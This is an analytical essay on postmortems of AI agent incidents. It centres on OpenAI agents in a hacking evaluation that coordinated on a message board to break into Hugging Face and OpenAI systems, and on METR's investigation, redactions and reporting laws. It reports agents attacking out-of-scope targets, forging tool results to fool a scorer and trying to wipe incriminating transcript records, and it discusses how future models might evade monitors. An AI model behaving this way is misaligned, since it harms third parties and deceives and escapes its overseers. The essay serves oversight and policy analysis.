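| System: learning | Training for persistence and teamwork | OpenAI's account; agents allowed more reasoning were likelier to join the board |
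| System: prompt and scaffold | Sparse prompt, no safety filters, no automatic review of risky commands | Preliminary tests by OpenAI |
| Contextual: task | Tasks that no model had ever solved | They made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board |
| Contextual: tools | Previously unknown flaws in Artifactory | OpenAI's system records |
| Contextual: information | Other agents' messages; Hugging Face logins exposed online | The message board and METR's transcripts |
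| Cognitive: understanding | False belief about how the scorer worked | Reasoning traces, and days of work that make little sense without it |
| Cognitive: decision-making | Joining the attack after noting that it was out of scope | The traces METR sampled |
| Supervision and organisation | Staff saw warning signs, but the runs continued and leaders did not learn of the board | OpenAI's account, without the staff's reasons |

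The table has no row for errors of action because the agents carried out the attack very well. Many of these causes would probably have led to trouble eventually. The last one is different because a single decision, to keep the evaluations off after the outage, would have prevented this particular attack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI started on or after 7 July.

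### What staff saw and decided

OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to recognise the problem. The first came in late May, when a team saw the message board. OpenAI doesn't describe what that team did next.

The second was the 27 June alert for a port sweep, in which a program tries to connect to many machines to see which will answer. Responders linked it to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run "was not required". There is no sign that they knew agents already had administrator control. Two days after the alert, agents were running their own code on Artifactory.

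The third came on 5 July, when responders investigating the outage found an account, storage areas and software add-ons that the agents had created without permission. They recognised that someone had administrator-level control and revoked the agents' credentials. But the incident response leaders still did not know about the message board, which on-call staff had identified eight days earlier, and they missed the significance of agents communicating with each other. OpenAI reported the software flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations the next day.

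This is the kind of failure Leveson looks for. The people with the authority to keep the evaluations off did not know a fact that others in the company knew. If they had known it, they might have seen a problem with the models as well as with a server.

The advice of 27 June may have seemed sensible at the time. ExploitGym exists to make agents attack software, so a hacking alert could have looked like the test working as planned. OpenAI also seems to have had no clear rule about which agent behaviour staff had to escalate, since its action plan includes writing one. These explanations are guesses, and the right fix depends on the actual reason for the advice.

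| What the on-call staff might have thought | Repair |
|---|---|
| Hacking alerts are normal during a hacking test | A list, for each evaluation, of what the agents may attack |
| We don't have the authority to stop a research run | A named person with that authority on every shift |
| Stopping the run would cost the researchers too much time | A promise that staff won't have to answer for the delay |
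| The agents can't reach anything important | A live test of the network limits |

OpenAI's plan covers the top two rows fairly directly. OpenAI promises severity-based triggers for escalation and clearer rules about who can pause or end an activity. The plan also covers the last row, through regular automated security tests. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

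The plan is less useful if the staff were worried about delaying research. Its 30-minute rule for severe alerts would help, but staff under that pressure might be too quick to call an alert false.

### Criticism of OpenAI's silence

In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) criticised OpenAI's report for a lack of self-reflection, "especially about decision making and safety culture". That is a fair description of the report, which explains in detail how agents moved through Hugging Face's systems but covers the decision of 27 June in one sentence.

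Blameless practice gives OpenAI a partial defence. Few people can have been on call that day, and colleagues could probably identify them even without names. Staff who expect their reasoning to appear in a public report, and then in the press, may tell the next investigator less. OpenAI also wrote that it was still reviewing the processes and working practices behind its response, so it may not have had a full answer in August.

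That defence is a good reason to leave out the responders' names but a poor reason to leave out their thinking. Allspaw wanted engineers to describe their expectations and assumptions so that others could learn from them. If the responders had thought the activity was normal for a hacking test, OpenAI could have said so in a sentence without naming anyone. Other companies that run similar tests would then have known to check for the same assumption.

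METR applied some of the same logic to OpenAI itself. METR writes in a footnote that it was aware its report might discourage AI developers from bringing in outside researchers after serious incidents. It says this concern "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims.

The worry is reasonable, because METR depends on companies choosing to give it access. But in a blameless review, an employer gives up punishment in exchange for the full story. When a company is the one treated more gently, the public loses some criticism and still learns only what the company agrees to release. METR's readers also can't tell which passages, if any, would have been harsher.

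### The dismissals of October 2026

About five weeks after the two reports came out, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

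OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its policies on handling information, but gave no specifics. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

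The three gave their side in a four-page letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang wrote that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she asked to have it removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department never completed the request. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter says Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

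The letter also denies that they leaked concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model to the news site *The Information*, which had published an article on the subject on 1 September. It warns that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside investigators much less access.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. No outsider has seen the policies or the findings of OpenAI's investigation, and both sides have an interest in how the dismissals look. The accounts may not conflict completely, since Korbak could have told METR something that he thought his job covered but OpenAI thought its rules forbade.

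A company can hold blameless reviews and still dismiss people who knowingly break rules on confidential information. But staff need to know in advance what those rules forbid, and here they have little information. They know that two people from the investigation lost their jobs over sensitive information, and that one of them says the reason was how he talked to the outside investigators. Employees who can't tell which conversations are safe have good reason to have fewer of them, even if OpenAI's decision was fair.

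The letter says current employees are already afraid to speak up. That is plausible, but the claim comes from people who no longer work there, and it would be hard to verify because unspoken concerns leave no record. The complaint also predates this dispute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI.

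OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty without discussing the three cases. It could give staff written examples of what they may tell an outside investigator, name someone who can approve unclear cases quickly, and promise that nobody will lose their job for following that person's advice. Keeping METR's access at least as broad as it was in August would also address one of the fears raised in the letter.

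The company has a practical reason to do this, since its new escalation process relies on employees as well as automated monitors to report misaligned behaviour. Its earliest disclosed sighting of the message board came from one of its own teams.

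## What is withheld from a published postmortem, and why

OpenAI dismissed three researchers over its rules on sensitive information. Such rules also limit what the public can read of an investigation, because a company that opens its records to outsiders can still cut what they publish. Companies usually cite trade secrets, security, users' privacy or a lawsuit. Any of these can be a good reason or an excuse for hiding an embarrassing passage, and a reader who sees only a gap can't tell which.

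### Trade secrets

The best commercial reason for keeping raw reasoning traces private is that rivals can train on them. A trace shows the steps towards an answer, so a model trained to imitate traces can pick up some of the skill behind them. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight model on just 1,000 questions with traces written by a Google model, and it became much better at competition maths. METR's transcripts from the Hugging Face attack would be a larger training set.

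Withholding short extracts to protect intellectual property is harder to defend. METR quoted over 100 pieces of raw reasoning in its private report to OpenAI, and OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed thirty in the public one. Another seventy or so fragments, many of them a sentence or two long, would be almost useless for training. A single fragment could still reveal a method, for instance by mentioning the size of the agent's computing budget. That risk justifies checking each extract, but a numerical limit also excludes harmless ones.

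Who chose the thirty extracts matters more than how many there were. If there were exactly 100 extracts, ten of them embarrassing to OpenAI, a random draw of thirty would have about a 2 percent chance of leaving out all ten, while a company making the choice itself could simply leave them out. METR doesn't explain in its footnote on the limit who chose the extracts or how. But METR could paraphrase passages it wasn't allowed to quote, so the limit did less damage than it might have.

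OpenAI also removed some figures on the length of the transcripts, which leaves readers with rough comparisons such as 10,000 novels. More seriously, it cut some background on how it had trained and used the research model. Rivals would probably learn more from that background than from any extract, so the trade-secret argument is stronger here. But OpenAI looked for the origins of the behaviour in training, so the cut removes evidence about a possible cause.

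### How METR marked what was missing

| Device | Example | What a reader can check | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw extract | "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" | Whether METR's interpretation fits the agent's words | That the surrounding text doesn't change the meaning |
| Paraphrase in curly brackets | An agent noticing other users' activity in the package store | Which words are METR's | That the rewording kept the tone and any hedges |
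| Angle brackets within a paraphrase | A phrase METR found unclear | Where METR was unsure | That METR was right about the rest |
| Partly replaced name | PHASEONE[big] | Which actions METR attributes to the same agent | That the missing part is sensitive |
| Labelled gap | The research model's training | The subject and the stated reason | That the reason fits the missing text |
| Summary statement | One sentence on the front page | Almost nothing directly | METR's judgement of what was important |

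Paraphrasing a trace can remove more evidence than it seems to. In one case, an agent's test of a forged tool result succeeded, and METR's paraphrase of its reasoning at that point begins with the word "Excitement" in square brackets. The agent may have written something like the outburst in the table's first row, or something much flatter. The paraphrase is enough for a reader interested in what the agent did, but not for someone studying how these models write about deception. As evidence, a paraphrase is much like a summarised trace, with the advantage that a person who had seen the original approved it.

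The label "[big]" suggests that OpenAI removed a large number from the agent's name. METR gives only "IP" as the reason. One guess is that the number revealed something about the model or the test. The replacement does little harm because METR uses it consistently, so readers can follow the agent across episodes.

METR says it also made corrections and edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's other comments. The report doesn't mark these changes. Many of them probably improved it, but readers who can see exactly where a paraphrase replaced thirty words of reasoning can't see where a blunt sentence was softened.

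The summary statement says that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Training was outside METR's scope, so a redacted fact about training could matter a great deal to a reader without being important to METR's conclusions. The statement also can't cover records that OpenAI never showed METR.

Still, the statement carries some weight, because METR doesn't always make it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, contains almost the same sentence. But at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence it had found most informative. METR's willingness to publish that makes its statement in other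 cases more believable. However, METR acknowledged in the pilot study that it had set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, so it may have let through some cuts that readers would have wanted to dispute.

A simpler approach is to list public and non-public evidence under separate headings, as METR (2026) did in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. Readers can then see which conclusions they could check for themselves. Postmortem writers could do the same for each contributing cause.

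### When the missing evidence changes the verdict

The most direct test of whether redactions matter is to compare the views of people who have read both versions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, did this for METR in October. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

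The internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contained examples that the public version left out. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version does include a detailed appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models, with a part on the limitations, but someone who read it carefully could still think better of the monitoring than someone who had seen the examples.

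Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It removed nothing from the reviewers' text, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions during its check. But readers, who learned that the examples had lowered the reviewers' opinion, still couldn't judge whether the examples justified it. The reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so Anthropic had already selected the evidence they saw.

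In a second comparison, the public and private versions differ in wording. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public sentence wasn't false, but it omitted how close to two the estimate was and how uncertain. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

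In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is less reassuring than the public sentence implies.

In both comparisons, the public version was more reassuring than the private one. Two cases from one company don't establish a pattern, and we know about them only because Anthropic let METR read the private text and describe the difference. If a company doesn't let outsiders read its private text, they can't make this comparison, so its public reports deserve at least as much suspicion.

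On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in the November assessment. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White wrote that the information was commercially sensitive and could "accelerate other AI developers". White also accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

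That answer combines a business reason with a public one. Anthropic would lose money by helping its rivals, and its chief executive has called for the whole industry to slow down, which would be harder if everyone had Anthropic's methods. The public reason is a serious one, but it supports the same redactions that a company with no interest in safety would want, so outsiders can't tell from the redactions which reason prevailed.

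METR published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is more useful than a bare statement that evidence was withheld, because a committee member could use it to request items one at a time. But METR warns that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed, and that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. When evidence is ambiguous, readers need to see more than the conclusion, because another competent person might have reached a different one.

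Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. Cotra was one of METR's investigators in the Hugging Face case but was writing in a personal capacity. The companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. People who never see a company's books can still use an accountant's signature because they know roughly which tests the accountant ran. METR's verdicts don't yet rest on a shared method of that kind, so readers lose more when the evidence behind them is hidden than they do when a company's books are.

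Sharing evidence can also improve a company's own account. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling material for METR in August found the transcripts that their first search had missed, and so learned of the break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Attack methods and monitoring

In the first days after an incident, withholding logs is easiest to justify on security grounds. The agents in the Hugging Face incident used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, which other companies also run, so readers could have used a complete log to attack those companies too. Logs can also contain passwords that still work, and publishing the logs unedited would expose those passwords. The agents got into Hugging Face partly through logins that someone had left exposed on the internet.

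This reason weakens as engineers fix the flaws and replace the passwords. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. An incident report could likewise give a date by which the missing section will appear. Hugging Face published code and evidence from its own systems about two weeks after shutting the agents out, which suggests a company can often release a good deal once it has made repairs.

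METR left out some of the search terms OpenAI had used to find transcripts because they named outside services that nobody had publicly connected with the incident. Those services might still have been making repairs, and OpenAI may have had to wait for them before publishing more. But the services' customers might want to know whether agents had reached their data, and they can't know to ask if the services aren't named.

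Passwords never need to appear in a published postmortem. An editor can replace each one with a label, such as "login A", and use the same label throughout. Readers can then see that an agent found login A on Thursday and used it on Saturday, which is all they need for the timeline. If the editor blacks out each password separately, readers can't tell that the login used on Saturday was the one found on Thursday.

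For text that has to stay hidden, a company can at least prove later that it hasn't rewritten it:

1. Add a long random string to each withheld passage and compute a hash of the two together.
2. Print the hash where the passage would have been, and keep the passage and the string.
3. If a court or regulator later obtains the passage, recompute the hash and compare.

The random string stops a reader from guessing a four-digit code by hashing every possibility until one matches. A matching hash shows that the passage hasn't changed since publication, but not that the company had a good reason to withhold it.

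Publishing details of monitoring is risky because future models may read them, just as the Hugging Face agents had read the ExploitGym paper. If a postmortem listed the exact phrases that trigger an alert, a later model could avoid them, which is a good reason to withhold the phrases. This risk is a poor reason to withhold how often the monitor failed, because a failure rate would give an agent little help in planning, and readers can use it to judge whether the safeguard works.

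### Users' data

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a leak of 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. A report on such a leak can say how many images leaked, when, and by what route without showing any of them. Printing even one as an illustration would expose the same person again. The people affected have a stronger claim to the details than the public does, because each of them needs to know which image leaked, and the company can tell them privately.

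Private details are harder to remove from an agent's transcript than from a set of images, because they appear in file names, command output and the agent's reasoning about both. In the architecture firm's case, an editor could remove the clients' names from the contracts and still leave a folder name that identifies a client. Removing the office manager's name would do little to hide that person's identity, because the firm has only one office manager.

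Replacing names with numbers gives limited protection. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries from more than 650,000 people for researchers, with a number in place of each user's name. *New York Times* reporters soon identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. People tell chatbots and agents far more than they told search engines in 2006.

Privacy therefore justifies leaving most full transcripts of ordinary use out of public reports, but the omission limits what researchers, as well as individual readers, can learn. Ezell and colleagues point out that incident reporting relies mostly on public data, which leaves out sensitive records such as an agent's reasoning and browser history. A researcher who compares a hundred published incidents may find permissions and prompts in many of them but reasoning in hardly any, and could wrongly conclude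 that reasoning seldom matters.

Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold transcripts in a case like the ExploitGym runs. The agents were working on software tests, not for customers, so their transcripts should contain little personal information beyond what they took from Hugging Face and other victims. An editor could remove that information and publish the rest.

### Lawsuits

A postmortem can become evidence against the company that wrote it. In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. Confidential legal advice is exempt. A separate rule, the work-product doctrine, exempts most documents prepared because of an expected lawsuit. Underlying facts are not exempt, and a company can't protect an existing log by sending it to a lawyer.

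Suppose one of the architecture firm's clients sues over the lost contracts.

| Document | Would it exist without the lawsuit? | Can the client usually get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of the agent's run | Yes | Yes, if it is relevant |
| Postmortem that the firm writes after every data loss | Yes | Yes |
| Expert's report that the firm's lawyer ordered for the defence | No | Usually not |
| Lawyer's advice on whether to settle | No | No |

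The difficult cases lie between the second and third rows. In 2019 an intruder took data on about 100 million people in the United States from the bank Capital One. The bank's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate, and customers who sued asked for its report. In May 2020, in *In re Capital One*, a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over the report, and a district judge upheld the order the following month.

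The judges considered whether the bank would have commissioned much the same report if nobody had been likely to sue. Mandiant already had a contract to respond to such incidents, and the agreement the lawyers signed described the same services. The bank had classed Mandiant's retainer as a "business critical" cost, not a legal one. It also gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. The judges concluded that the bank hadn't shown that the lawsuit made a real difference to the report.

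The retailer Target did better in 2015, after a large theft of its customers' card data. It had set up one investigation to find out what had happened and another to help its lawyers advise the company. The court allowed Target to withhold most of the second investigation's documents because the customers could learn the facts from the first. An AI company could copy this by publishing a factual postmortem and keeping the legal advice separate.

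Many companies respond to the legal risk by writing less. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that lawyers who manage the response to a breach often tell investigators not to produce a written report, or to leave out recommendations. This protects the company in court, but it is worse than keeping a full report unpublished, because the company's own engineers may never get a full account of what went wrong.

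Under US evidence rules, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent, so an action plan is less risky than it may look. But many courts have held that this protection doesn't cover the analysis that led to the repair. Writing "we should have responded earlier" is therefore riskier than promising to respond faster next time, and a company's lawyers will probably prefer "could have" to "should have".

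Courts have also ruled on access to chat logs. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles to train models. From May to September 2025, a court order required OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. OpenAI objected that almost all of the conversations were irrelevant to the case. The magistrate judge found that even those containing none of the newspaper's text could bear on OpenAI's defence that it had made fair use of the articles.

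Users' privacy didn't prevent disclosure in that case, but it did affect the terms. Only the opposing side's lawyers and experts could see the conversations, under a confidentiality order, and the same was true of the Capital One report. An injured party who is able to sue can get a transcript through discovery, but others who might learn from the incident still can't see it.

### The comparison with cockpit voice recordings

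Aviation investigators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A cockpit voice recorder captures what pilots say during a flight, including remarks with no bearing on a crash and sometimes their last words. US law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, from releasing the recording. But the Board must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports.

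The law also restricts discovery, so someone suing over a crash can obtain the unpublished parts only if a judge reviews them privately and decides that a fair trial requires it. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international aviation treaty, similarly requires countries to reserve cockpit recordings for accident investigation unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of releasing them outweighs the harm to future investigations. A final report may include transcripts only where they are relevant to the analysis.

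The Board's transcripts use marks much like METR's. A number sign replaces a swear word, an asterisk stands for an unintelligible word, and round brackets enclose a doubtful one. Representatives of the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union usually help to prepare the transcript, so people with opposing interests check it for mistaken or slanted readings. METR's paraphrases had to satisfy METR and OpenAI, but nobody represented Hugging Face.

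The reasons for protecting pilots also apply to some people in an agent's transcript. Pilots accept a microphone at work partly because they expect investigators to use the recording for safety, not gossip. An employee who types a careless instruction, or an engineer who answers an alert at night, needs similar confidence that a frank message won't end up in a newspaper. A report can protect these people by publishing the relevant lines without names, as the Board does.

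These reasons don't apply to the agent itself, which is a product with no colleagues or family to embarrass. A reasoning trace reads like speech, but it may have more in common with flight data, such as speed and altitude, than with a cockpit voice recording. US law gives flight data no comparable protection, and the Board routinely publishes it. The comparison isn't exact, because a rival can use traces to train a better model, and flight data offers no similar advantage.

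If later models learn from published postmortems that investigators read reasoning traces, they may write less openly in them than the Hugging Face agents did. Nobody knows how large this effect would be. Developers could reduce it by removing such postmortems from their training data, and the public could still read them.

Crash investigations also differ from this one in who controls the records. After a crash, the Board takes the recorder to its own laboratory and decides which parts of the transcript are relevant. The records of the Hugging Face attack were on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI chose which transcripts METR received.

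US law lets the Board publish a manufacturer's trade secret to protect health and safety, normally after telling the company and hearing its objections. In METR's investigation, by contrast, OpenAI had the final say over redacting anything that wasn't already public, though METR could object to a redaction and negotiate over how to describe it.

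## Legal reporting duties and outside investigators

OpenAI voluntarily let METR see its transcripts, and METR would have had no legal right to them if OpenAI had refused. Governments have begun to require AI companies to report incidents, but most of the rules let a company describe what its agent did without handing over the transcripts.

### What the laws require

| Law | Who must act | Trigger | Deadline | Records the text names |
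|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breach of fundamental rights law, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | None, though other articles require "logs" |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | "Relevant information" |
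| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed it | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | The model's inputs and outputs, as part of a root cause analysis |
| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A short, plain statement |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer with revenue over $500 million | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | A short, plain statement |
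| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developer | None needed for the audit | Yearly, from 2028 | An independent audit |

The AI Act has the most detailed rules on logs, but they cover only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. The architecture firm's agent would almost certainly not be one. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep those logs for at least six months if they are under its control. Article 26 requires the deployer to do the same, and to inform the provider and the authorities immediately if it finds a serious incident.

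These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 12 also leaves open what an agent's log should contain. It lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. A company could record every tool call, discard the reasoning trace and argue that it had complied. A deployer with only an encrypted copy of the trace could also argue that the readable version was never under its control.

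Six months can also be too short a time to keep transcripts. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems in January 2026, and Anthropic found the incident in August. Transcripts deleted after six months would have been gone by then.

Article 73 gives evidence some protection. After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it but may not, before telling the authorities, alter the AI system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The rule covers the AI system, but much of the evidence in an agent incident is elsewhere. For example, OpenAI's rebuild of Artifactory in July removed the agents' messages from the running service without changing the model.

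### General-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models are more relevant to the incidents described so far, and they are already in force. Article 55 has applied since August 2025 to models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The European Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

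The article itself doesn't set a deadline in days, but the Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, does. A signatory sends a first report within the deadline, updates it at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The root cause analysis has to describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. Signatories keep the documentation for at least five years. These rules come close to requiring a transcript, but a company could probably satisfy them with a careful description of one.

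Under the Code's separate measure on monitoring models after release, signatories are to give independent evaluators access to the chains of thought of their most capable released models, where these are available. Evaluators could use that access to study how a model usually reasons, but it doesn't extend to the traces from a particular incident.

It is also unclear how much of the Hugging Face attack these rules would cover. The AI Act excludes most research and testing done before a model goes on the market. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that was never on the market, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was. A regulator could therefore have authority over only about 5 percent of the agents in the attack.

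### The American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, avoids that problem. It covers developers' internal use of their models, and the form for reporting an incident has to ask whether internal use was involved. Its threshold is much higher, however. A critical safety incident means one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
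- a "catastrophic risk" materialises, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and nothing in the published accounts suggests damage on the scale of $1 billion, which leaves deception as the possible ground for a report. Agents falsified tool results to fool a scorer, and because ExploitGym is a test of hacking, OpenAI couldn't easily say that it had set out to provoke deception. But the forgeries METR found were small and obvious, and lawyers could argue either way about whether they showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from the state's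 public records law, so outsiders may never learn how a developer answered that question.

SB 53 also protects safety staff from retaliation when they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. That list doesn't include private investigators such as METR, so an employee in Tomek Korbak's position couldn't rely on this provision for anything he had told METR.

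New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which is broadly similar, takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Auditors could find problems that no incident report would cover, because they don't depend on the company noticing an incident first.

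California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI's agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI linked the activity to its agents on 19 and 20 July. A company that monitored its agents less closely would have had a later deadline, and if it never discovered the incident, the 15 days would never have started.

### METR's terms at OpenAI

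Much more of the public evidence about the Hugging Face attack came from a voluntary agreement. METR and Redwood Research agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and began a planned two-day visit that evening. OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August after they raised questions about how it had selected the transcripts. It invited them again for 15 and 16 August, when it supplied the larger set of transcripts.

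METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of the models. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly. From the start, they could describe the general scope and terms of the work, and OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't already public.

The agreement listed seven questions. The first six resemble questions in a plan for such investigations that METR had published the day before. Some of the plan's other questions are not in the agreement.

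| Question | In scope? |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and were they in use inside OpenAI or only under test? | Yes |
| What instructions did the agents have? | Yes |
| What did they do, and in what order? | Yes |
| What was their reasoning, and how did it change? | Yes |
| Did they take steps to conceal their actions? | Yes |
| Did they work together, and how? | Yes |
| Did ExploitGym contribute to the behaviour? | Yes, at OpenAI's request |
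| Was the attack part of a wider pattern? | No |
| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | No |
| How did the behaviour arise in training, and what would correct it? | No |
| Did agents use the message board to attack anyone else? | No |
| Did OpenAI's safeguards and response work? | No |

The question OpenAI added is fair, but it is also the one most likely to shift some of the blame from the model to the test. METR's answer does this to a degree by citing an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's target programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness. That is higher than the 22 percent of tasks that OpenAI says no model has ever solved. Models may have solved some of the supposedly impossible tasks by another route, or one of the estimates may be inaccurate.

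OpenAI also chose the start and end dates. It told METR that agents first gained administrator control of Artifactory on 26 June and made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. The end date is well supported, because Hugging Face's account and METR's transcripts both show the agents losing access then. METR had no mandate to check the start date.

The end date makes sense for an inquiry into Hugging Face, but it excludes the six days in which agents went on to attack OpenAI. METR reports that some agents tried to reset their containers to wipe incriminating parts of their own transcripts. It is fairly confident that none succeeded by 13 July, but does not have that confidence about the following days, when agents had more control over OpenAI's systems.

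### Criticism of the terms, and METR's reply

Some readers welcomed the report but thought the inquiry was far too small and narrow. They objected that it left out the attack on OpenAI's own systems, didn't address whether there was a wider pattern, and that the investigators could not experiment on the main model. Some also questioned the inquiry's independence, because METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI could therefore get credit for an independent investigation while controlling what it covered.

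The scope of METR's investigation excluded the questions that matter most for predicting the next incident. Readers of its report learn in detail how 700 agents behaved during one week, but not whether the same model had done anything comparable elsewhere. Several OpenAI researchers told METR about the earlier message boards, but the agreement didn't allow it to follow up.

METR replied that companies have to stay willing to let investigators in, and it called the exercise "an excellent precedent". In its earlier pilot study of four AI companies, METR also offered participants a "silent exit option", partly to maintain good relations. The name suggests that a company could drop out without public notice. If so, readers can't know whether the companies that remained were the ones with the least to hide.

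Some of the evidence supports METR's approach. OpenAI did not have to invite the investigators back or give them more data, and a more confrontational investigator might have had only two days and 285 transcripts. But nobody can know what terms METR would have obtained by holding out for more, and a company that has secured a narrow inquiry once has good reason to offer the same terms again.

### Wider access at Anthropic

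In September 2026, Anthropic announced a broader agreement, under which METR would investigate the four incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during tests. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. The first term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

Anthropic's change of mind about three of the incidents shows why a second opinion would be useful. On 30 July the company described them as closer to operational failures. It said the models had attacked real targets because they believed, as they had written in their reasoning, that the targets were part of a simulation. By September it had re-run parts of the transcripts and examined the models' internal activity. It now thinks the models were reckless and read the evidence in a biased way that let them carry on.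 It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

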